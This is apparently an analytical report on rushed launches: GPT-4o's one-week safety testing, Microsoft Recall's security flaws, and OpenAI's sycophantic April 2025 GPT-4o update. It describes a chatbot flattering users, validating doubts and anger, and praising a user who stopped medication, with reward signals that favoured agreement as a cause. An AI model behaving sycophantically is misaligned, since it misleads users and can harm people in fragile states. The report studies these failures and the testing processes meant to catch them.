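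Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified on 7 May. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she told the jury that OpenAI had shifted from research to products, and gave the release in India as an example. TokenFeed adds that she did not consider the model especially dangerous but worried about the precedent.

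Both are short second-hand summaries. A longer courtroom report by The Mendocino Voice (2026) covers Campbell's evidence about the closure of OpenAI's safety teams but does not mention India. Her general complaint is therefore better documented than her exact view of the Indian test.

The worry about precedent makes sense even if the model was harmless. Reviewers look for dangers that the product team has missed, so a company that skips the review whenever it feels confident will skip it in some of the cases that matter. The two companies had already agreed which models were powerful enough to need a review, and by the New Yorker's account this was one of them. That agreement addresses the objection that reviewing every harmless model wastes time.

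thezvi also disputes that the test was harmless, arguing that it permanently put the idea of "Sydney", a name the Bing chatbot used for itself, into the text from which later models learn. The post offers no evidence of how much this affected them, and Bing's public launch would probably have had a similar effect a few months later.

The jury also heard a recorded deposition in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, testified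 that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was only asked to assume that the events had happened, The Mendocino Voice reports.

Altman denied trying to deceive the directors and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its board, who testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after both the Indian test and the launch of GPT-4o.

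On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a related claim against Microsoft. The verdict did not decide whether Microsoft should have waited for the board, whether Altman misled anyone about a review, or whether OpenAI neglected safety. Musk said he would appeal.

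### GPT-4o's week of testing

By the time it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI had its own review board, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the December 2023 plan that created it, the group would send its reports to the company's leaders and directors at the same time, ETV Bharat reported. GPT-4o was the first big test of this arrangement.

In July 2024 The Washington Post published an account of that test, which the Sun Journal also carried. Three unnamed people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted the work into one week despite complaints from employees.

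A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, also spoke anonymously but defended the result. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed", and described what the team had done to prepare:

- In April, when he realised that time would be short, he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
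- A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start as soon as the model arrived.
- It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had initially held back some multimedia features so that safety work could continue. But the preparedness representative told the Post that the team had agreed, "Let's not do it again", and was rethinking its whole approach.

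The two sides agree on most of the facts, including the single week of testing, but disagree about whether a week was enough. A team can run every planned test in a week and still lack time to repeat a doubtful one or think about an unexpected answer. The warning to the advisory group suggests that the reviewers, like the testers, lost time.

The fallback plan was the most useful preparation. A week left little time to fix a fault, but with an older, tested version ready, OpenAI could respond to a bad result by releasing that version on the planned date. The plan also makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI would probably have had a launch to celebrate whichever version it released. But the plan would have worked only if the testers had noticed a problem within the week and the leaders had agreed that it was alarming.

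Two other statements in the Post's article are weaker evidence about this launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more powerful AI, resigned days after it and wrote of the company as a whole that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, before the week of testing.

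### What the week did and did not cover

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, shows that the single week was only part of the safety work. More than 100 people from outside the company attacked versions of the model in four phases between early March and late June.

| Phase | Outside testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, with one question at a time |
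| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, including longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, through the voice feature of the iPhone app |

The week the Post described was for the Preparedness Framework tests, which cover catastrophic risks in four categories. At the time, OpenAI rated each category low, medium, high or critical, and its written rules barred the release of any model that scored above medium with safeguards in place. GPT-4o met that requirement, scoring low in three categories and "borderline medium" in the fourth, persuasion.

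The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account in September 2024, also from unnamed people. They said that safety staff had nine days, worked 20-hour days and could not double-check their work, and that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The sources may have given a week and nine days only because they counted different things. The persuasion result is harder to reconcile with the published score, which was within the limit. The Journal's sources may have meant a stricter internal standard, or OpenAI may have changed the model or the assessment before August. If the Journal's sources were right, the first results were less reliable than they looked on launch day.

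OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, but not all of it.

| Part of the release | On 13 May 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image understanding | Released | Updated several times |
| New voice conversations | Held back | In a limited trial by 8 August |
| Preparedness tests | Done in one week | Scores published on 8 August |
| Outside red teaming | Unfinished | Continued to late June, and still going on in August for the version offered to developers |
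| System card | Not published | Published on 8 August, 87 days after launch |

The voice feature is the best support for Held's reply. It carried risks that text did not, such as imitating a real person's voice or identifying a stranger from a recording. In rare cases during testing, the model began speaking in a voice like the user's own. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few approved voices and added a filter that checks the voice as the model speaks and stops the output if the voice changes. In the company's own tests, the filter caught every meaningful change of voice.

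Further training also improved how the model handled questions about speakers.

| Behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice when it should | 83% | 98% |
| Names the speaker of a famous quotation when it should | 70% | 83% |
| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits, such as accent or intelligence | 60% | 84% |

OpenAI also took quick measures. It adapted text filters to work on audio, blocked music and, for the limited trial, instructed the model not to sing. But it had time to retrain the model too. The figures do not show how much of the improvement came after 13 May, so they cannot prove that the delay produced it. They do show the kind of work a company can do when it does not tie its riskiest feature to the launch date.

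### The lawsuits over the launch date

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that this squeezed months of planned safety work into a week and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time.

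The family would have to prove these claims. The dates fit a race with Google, and the Journal's sources also said that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch before Google's conference. But the dates alone cannot show when OpenAI originally meant to launch. The Post's account in the Sun Journal supports the claims about the single week of testing and the staff complaints, but does not mention months of planned tests or a personal refusal by Altman. The complaint also presents Saunders's remark about rushed work as a revelation made after the launch, without mentioning that he had left the company three months before the launch.

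Edelson PC also alleges that the rush cut short work on the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. According to the complaint, this left the rules contradictory, so that ChatGPT had to refuse requests about self-harm while assuming that users had good intentions. But elsewhere the lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm five days before the launch to keep users engaged. Both allegations could be true, but only the first would be an effect of the deadline, because more time would not have changed rules that OpenAI chose because it preferred them.

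OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT and got around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The same month, seven more suits in California accused the company of rushing GPT-4o to beat Google. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported.

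### Whether a longer window would have helped

Even the employees who complained to the Post expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and the published scores allowed the release. A few more weeks would probably have led to the same decision on the catastrophic risks that the week was meant to cover. The extra time would have let the team repeat doubtful tests and the advisory group question the results. If the Journal's account is right, it might also have revealed the persuasion problem before the launch.

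For self-harm, the type of test probably mattered more than the time available. Edelson PC cites figures from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a later model. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked it a single harmful question, but 73.5% when they used conversations with several exchanges. A team that spent another month asking single questions would still have seen a perfect score.

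Outside testers held longer conversations with GPT-4o in three of the four phases of red teaming, so the lawyers go too far when they infer that OpenAI had tested the model's safety almost entirely with single questions. But red teamers look for examples of failure and do not usually measure how often it happens. With more time before the launch, OpenAI might have turned the testers' longer conversations into a scored test, as it did with some of their other findings. It might equally have spent the time on something else, since the first scores of this kind that the lawsuit cites came out 15 months after the launch.

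OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The lawyers treat this as an admission that the company may have known at launch. The wording is also consistent with OpenAI learning it from users after launch, which is how defenders of early release expect companies to find such faults. This fault concerned people at risk of suicide, and correcting it later could not undo the harm to them.

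The link between the week in May 2024 and Raine's death is also indirect. He began using ChatGPT regularly that September, and OpenAI changed both the model and its rules several times after the launch. The plaintiffs themselves blame a further change to the rules in February 2025. Better tests before the launch could have exposed a weakness that lasted through those changes, but not one that the changes introduced.

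OpenAI changed its oversight two weeks after launching GPT-4o, announcing its board's Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Held also told the Post that the company had committed to allowing more time for testing in future, although testers of some later models reported having even less.

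## Microsoft Recall: security added after the announcement

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the user's screen every few seconds and makes the contents searchable. Microsoft planned to release it four weeks later on a new line of laptops. Security researchers then got early copies working and found that malware could easily steal the stored data. Microsoft promised new safeguards, then postponed Recall and redesigned much of it. The laptops still went on sale on the planned date, without Recall.

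### What Recall does

Recall lets someone who remembers seeing a recipe, but not where, search for it and go back to the moment it was on the screen. AI software on the computer reads and indexes the words in each snapshot, Microsoft's term for a picture of the screen. Recall works only on Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a chip designed for AI.

Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) promised that snapshots would stay on the computer and that Microsoft would neither receive them nor train AI on them. This protects users from Microsoft, but it also leaves a long record of their activity in one place for a thief to find. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft, reported in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that even messages a user had deleted stayed in the record.

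### From the security memo to the announcement

Microsoft was already under pressure over security when it announced Recall. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to get into the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider giving new features a lower priority until security had substantially improved. It also wanted companies to assess and deal with the security risks of every new feature before releasing it.

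Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded with a memo to all staff titled *Prioritizing security above all else*. He told anyone who had to choose between security and another priority to "Do security", even if that sometimes meant putting it ahead of new features. He also committed the whole company to the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft had started the previous November, and listed "secure by design" as its first principle.

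| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Microsoft starts the Secure Future Initiative |
| April 2024 | The Cyber Safety Review Board's report becomes public |
| 3 May 2024 | Nadella tells staff to put security first |
| 20 May 2024 | Microsoft announces Recall, with a release planned for 18 June |
| 7 June 2024 | Microsoft promises more safeguards by 18 June |
| 13 June 2024 | Microsoft postpones Recall |
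| 18 June 2024 | Copilot+ PCs go on sale without it |
| 27 September 2024 | Microsoft describes a redesigned version |
| 22 November 2024 | Volunteer testers get the first public preview |
| April 2025 | Recall reaches Copilot+ PC owners in general |

When Microsoft postponed Recall, it expected to give testers a preview "in the coming weeks". They waited five months, and Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) shows that testers with AMD or Intel machines waited two weeks longer. According to a timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss, Microsoft also missed a release planned for October and made Recall generally available in April 2025, ten months late.

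### What researchers found in the early version

Beaumont got Recall running on a computer without the special chip. He found that it saved the words from each snapshot as plain text in an ordinary database file in the user's folder. He could also read the file from a second account on the same computer.

Microsoft had said that Recall's data was encrypted. But disk encryption mainly protects a computer that is switched off, for example after a theft. Once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for the programs the owner runs, including malware installed by mistake.

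To test this, Beaumont infected his own machine with common data-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the malware had copied his Recall data. Several days of records took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could have copied months of activity in seconds.

The stolen records could have included passwords. Beaumont quoted Microsoft's own FAQ, which warned that Recall would not hide "passwords or financial account numbers".

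The changes Microsoft announced on 7 June addressed several of the weaknesses Beaumont had described. He was testing unreleased software on hardware it was not meant for, and Microsoft might have fixed some of these problems before 18 June anyway. In the post announcing the changes, Microsoft stated that encryption stopped even administrators from seeing another user's snapshots. This conflicts with Beaumont's test from a second account, unless Microsoft was describing the version with the fixes.

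### Which safeguards came when

Most of Microsoft's 7 June post described protections that Recall already had, as HotHardware pointed out in *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*. The new protections covered the default setting, sign-in and encryption. In September, Microsoft described a deeper redesign in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024).

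| Safeguard | At the announcement | Promised on 7 June 2024 | In the later redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No. Recall was on unless the buyer turned it off | Off unless the user turns it on | Still off by default, and users can remove Recall entirely |
| Encryption tied to login | Disk encryption only, with the text readable once the user had logged in | Recall decrypts snapshots only after the user signs in again, and encrypts the search index | A security chip protects the keys, which are tied to the user's sign-in identity |
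| Sign-in before use | No separate check | The user must prove they are present, for example with their face or fingerprint, to view or search snapshots | The same check for changing settings, and access that expires after a time |
| Filtering of sensitive content | Users could exclude apps and websites, and Recall skipped private browsing in Microsoft's own browser | No new filter | A filter, on by default, that reduces the storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers |
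| Isolation of the data | None. The text was in an ordinary file | None announced | Recall decrypts and processes snapshots in a protected area of memory |

No customer received the June version, because Microsoft postponed Recall six days after describing it.

The biggest change was a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even someone with full control of Windows is not supposed to be able to read. Recall searches the snapshots there and returns only what the user has asked to see.

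In June, Microsoft offered a different default and a stronger sign-in check but left isolation and the new filter for later. This broadly fits the prediction that a company with little time will favour measures it can add at the end. The encryption fits less well, because it changed how Recall stored its data. Microsoft may have been able to promise it so quickly because engineers had already started work on it. Unnamed sources told Tom Warren, a reporter at The Verge, that the company had been developing and testing some changes for months.

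Microsoft wrote that its security team had spent months reviewing the redesign and trying to break into it, and that an outside company had done an independent test. It did not name the company or say what faults either team found.

### Why there was no public preview

Microsoft usually tests new Windows features with volunteers in its Windows Insider Program. Warren's *Xbox delivered and Windows scrambles to secure Recall* reports that the company developed Recall in secret and did not test it publicly with those volunteers. Microsoft's original plan described the June release as a preview, but every buyer of a Copilot+ PC would have received Recall already switched on.

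Warren does not give a reason for the secrecy. Microsoft may have wanted to save its main new feature for its May event, and a public test would have revealed it early. The hardware also made a normal preview difficult. When Microsoft later offered Recall to Insiders, it required a Copilot+ PC, and nobody could buy one before 18 June. But Beaumont and Warren both ran early copies on other machines, so Microsoft could probably have arranged some outside testing, even if the testers had to agree to keep it secret.

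The laptop launch also made late fixes harder. Warren reports in *Microsoft's embarrassing Recall* that PC makers were already installing the final version of Windows on their machines by the time Microsoft promised its changes. Engineers had 11 days to finish and test the new encryption and sign-in checks, then get them onto those machines.

Removing Recall was easier than delaying the laptops, and a delay would have hurt several companies that had no part in designing the feature. Microsoft changed the setup process to remove it, and the PC makers could sell their laptops on time. Microsoft still lost some of the benefit of the launch, because there were few reviews when the machines went on sale. Most manufacturers did not start sending out laptops for review until 18 June, which Warren blames on the trouble with Recall.

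### Whether the security policy failed or worked

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified about the company's security failures to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives on 13 June, the day Microsoft postponed Recall. He called Recall "a great lesson" in making security part of everyone's job and said Microsoft still had time to get the feature right because it had not yet launched. The Record reported that he presented the episode as evidence that Microsoft's commitment to security was having an effect.

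Nadella had told staff that security might have to come before new features, and two of Microsoft's later decisions are consistent with that policy having worked. Microsoft held back Recall, which it had advertised heavily, and kept working on it for months after the June fixes, although it could have released it with those fixes alone.

The weakness in Smith's argument is that outsiders raised the alarm. Warren thinks that Microsoft would "almost certainly" have released Recall on 18 June if copies had not leaked. That is a reporter's judgement, but Microsoft's behaviour supports it. The company had announced a firm date for a feature that was on by default and stored its text unencrypted, and on 7 June it still planned to meet that date. Bad publicity and a hearing in Congress could also explain the delay, even if the policy had no effect.

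According to Warren's sources, Microsoft created Recall before it started the Secure Future Initiative, which partly excuses the initiative for not preventing Recall's security problems. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, wrote that Recall appeared to have skipped any secure-by-design review. The firm inferred this from the state of the product, and the inference is hard to reconcile with Warren's report that Microsoft later found some of the problems itself.

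If Warren's sources are right, Microsoft's more serious failure was announcing Recall when someone inside the company already knew about at least some of the problems. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle had long required engineers to plan for attacks during design, so the risk from malware should not have been a surprise. The policy did not stop Microsoft from announcing an insecure design, although it may have made the later delay easier to defend inside the company. This conclusion could change if internal records from before the leak showed that someone had already refused to release Recall without the fixes.

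### Pay and promotion

Nadella's memo also promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress in security. By the time of the hearing, Microsoft had decided that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of their bonuses. When committee member Seth Magaziner asked how large that part was, Smith guessed 15% or 20% of cash pay, and much less once stock was included. On those figures, security would determine about 5% to 7% of an executive's cash pay.

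Magaziner also worried about the product managers who decide what to work on. He cited an article published that morning in which a former Microsoft employee said that people were promoted for releasing "the new shiny thing" and not for fixing security bugs. Smith replied that every employee's reviews would now cover security and that those reviews influenced bonuses, though not by a fixed formula. Microsoft's head of personnel, Kathleen Hogan, said that this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*.

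Microsoft was due to change its staff reviews with the new financial year, after it had already announced and postponed Recall, so the episode cannot show whether the new incentives work. Magaziner also pointed out that a security failure may come to light years after Microsoft has paid the bonus. He suggested letting the company take the money back.

### The redesigned version

In April 2026 Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist who had also exposed flaws in the original Recall, published a tool that extracts data from the redesigned version. CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) reports that malware running under the user's account could copy everything Recall had captured, without administrator rights or breaking the encryption. The tool takes the data after Recall has decrypted it and passed it from the enclave to a less protected program.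 PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes Hagenah as saying "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early". Beaumont confirmed the problem, according to daily.dev's summary of the CSO Online report.

Microsoft replied that the bypass was not a vulnerability because Recall was working within its documented security design, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The attack requires access as the logged-in user and works only after that user has signed in to Recall.

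The redesign improves security, since malware could previously read the file whenever the owner was logged in. Microsoft is also right that software running as the user can often see what the user sees. But Recall holds months of activity, far more than the few documents an ordinary program shows at a time. Microsoft had said in September 2024 that its time limits would restrict malware trying to "ride along" when a user signed in, yet Hagenah's tool appears to ride along in this way.

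Microsoft closed Hagenah's report, and as of April 2026 Recall was still available on Copilot+ PCs for people who turned it on. Microsoft has changed the default on new machines so that Recall keeps snapshots for 90 days instead of indefinitely. This limits how much a thief can take, but users can still keep snapshots for longer.

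## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: which test results could stop a launch

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. On 2 May OpenAI published a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how staff check a new model and which checks can stop a launch.

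### What sycophancy means

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI's rules for its models already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

Besides flattering users, the April version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, by OpenAI's account. ChatGPT told one user that a joke plan for a cafe selling soggy cereal "has potential", according to a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In a more worrying report cited by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said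 it was proud of the user for speaking up.

### How several improvements produced a fault

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine the good ones into a single model. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

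The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

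An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and three separate changes each add 1.2 points to the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the candid answer 1.8 points ahead, but all three together add 3.6 points and put the flattering answer 0.6 points ahead. Engineers who tested each change alone would not see the problem. To find it, they would have to test the combined model for flattery.

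OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no actual weights. The Times reports more simply that OpenAI gave too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts include user feedback as a cause, but they differ on how much the other changes mattered.

### The checks before release

The postmortem describes the checks in place that April. The last column combines OpenAI's account of each check with what happened to this update.

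| Check | What staff examine | Whether it could stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI names no score that would have done so |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff who spend time talking to it | Only if the people deciding on the launch accepted the experts' opinion |
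| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, but tests for false statements and deception mostly tracked progress |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and resistance to deliberate attacks | OpenAI uses these for its most advanced models and red-teams risky new features, so this update may have had neither |
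| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small number of users try the new version | OpenAI names no rule, but good results decided the matter |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as "blocking", and they mainly covered deliberate misuse of the model. Sycophancy can harm users with no bad intentions, so a model could pass these tests and still be dangerous to them.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already developing sycophancy tests, and that its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI could therefore have copied an existing method. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone could object to a release but evidently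 could not stop it, so the case looks like an ownership gap.

The A/B tests had a different weakness. They compared versions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to improve those ratings. A model trained to please users would probably do well on that measure, so the good result was poor evidence that the new training signal had worked as intended.

### The decision to launch

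Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to their account, engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

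OpenAI's Model Behavior team then tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's postmortem lists such spot checks before the A/B tests, but the Times places them afterwards, which would mean the team was objecting to a version that had already won those tests.

The accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed it informally and never recorded it as a test result. But if the employees are right, the company had a clearer warning than it described in its postmortem.

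OpenAI acknowledged that it had considered holding the update back based on the experts' opinions alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts' vibe checks.

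The decision was harder to get right at the time than it seems in hindsight. Experts' unease can be a matter of taste, and a company that stopped whenever a tester disliked something might release very little. OpenAI's postmortem gives no record of how often the experts had disliked a version that turned out to be fine, so it can't be used to judge how reliable they were.

OpenAI could have delayed HH for a few days to investigate. Staff could have described a few hundred bad ideas to the old and new versions and counted how often each praised them. This would have replaced a vague objection with a number to compare with the A/B results.

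Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who authorised the release. The Times identifies Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as the person overseeing the update, but does not report who made the final decision.

### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Altman announces that it has improved "both intelligence and personality" |
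| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should, and late that night changes its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full postmortem |

OpenAI can reasonably reply that it found the fault and reversed the update within days. The update supports the case for learning from real use more strongly than many releases would, because OpenAI could withdraw it. Most users were probably annoyed at worst.

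Even so, the fault reached a very large number of people within a few days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Some of them would have been in a fragile state.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the worst version, but the rollback solved only part of the problem, and the company was much slower to address the underlying sycophancy. It went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

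A more lasting fix came in August with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that instructions are easy to change but have less effect than further training, so the company trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. On a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The retrained model reached users more than three months after OpenAI changed the instructions, which had taken a weekend.

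The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases cannot be attributed to the April update, which was in use for only a few days, but they suggest why a milder form of the same fault could matter if it lasted for months.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and made three broader promises:

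- It would treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect or came from experts' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or had them independently verified. The GPT-5 scores followed a week later and are the best evidence that OpenAI started testing for sycophancy. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. In April, emotional reliance had still been a research topic outside the release process.

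OpenAI has since published less about sycophancy itself. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), for the default model released in March 2026, contains no sycophancy score. OpenAI instead simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and checked every answer from the model. It used the same method for the next default model in May and for GPT-6 Astra in September, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These tests should catch some of the most dangerous kinds of sycophancy, but not praise for a foolish business plan. OpenAI may also run sycophancy tests that it doesn't publish.

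OpenAI has done better at disclosing known limitations. In April 2025 it published system cards only for big launches, but the later card for GPT-5.3 Instant reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in self-harm tests. OpenAI released the model anyway, after trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm.

That decision resembles the one in April 2025, because OpenAI again gave more weight to good results from real users than to a warning. But this time OpenAI looked for the specific harm among those users, and the warning came from deliberately difficult tests, so a lower score need not mean more harm in ordinary use. The next model's scores raise a different problem. On the standard self-harm test, where higher is better, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.936, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.884 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.878. OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 Instant comparable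 to GPT-5.3 Instant. If each model only has to match its predecessor, a decline that OpenAI accepts once can lower the standard for later models.

A good blocking test for sycophancy is also hard to write. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so a good score on similar tests is less convincing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that such training will eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice, though he considers subtler sycophancy a large improvement in the short term.

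An average can also hide a serious problem. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to the passage Willison quotes, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company that blocked releases based only on the overall figure could miss the two subjects where its model was most sycophantic.

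### How far this was a deadline case

OpenAI's postmortem doesn't mention an external deadline for the update. The company considered the update too subtle to announce in advance, so a delay wouldn't have forced it to cancel any event and would have disappointed few customers. Georgetown Law notes that the Financial Times had reported earlier that month that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time, but gives no evidence that the cuts affected this update.

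More time alone might not have changed the result, since the experts had raised their concerns before the launch. They had neither a test score to support those concerns nor the authority to stop the release without one. OpenAI's rule was in effect to release an update with good scores unless another score was bad, so a risk that no test measured could not stop a release, however long the testing lasted.

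The pace of updates may still have mattered. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, staff may start to treat each update as routine, and a long investigation of one version can delay the next. This pressure is weaker than that of a fixed launch date. An internal schedule with a target date for HH would make the case for a deadline much stronger.

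The better-documented pressure was to increase use of ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 (reposted in Low, 2025) that relying on user feedback had significantly increased the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. According to the Times, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That target had a deadline, but the announcement came six months after the sycophantic update.

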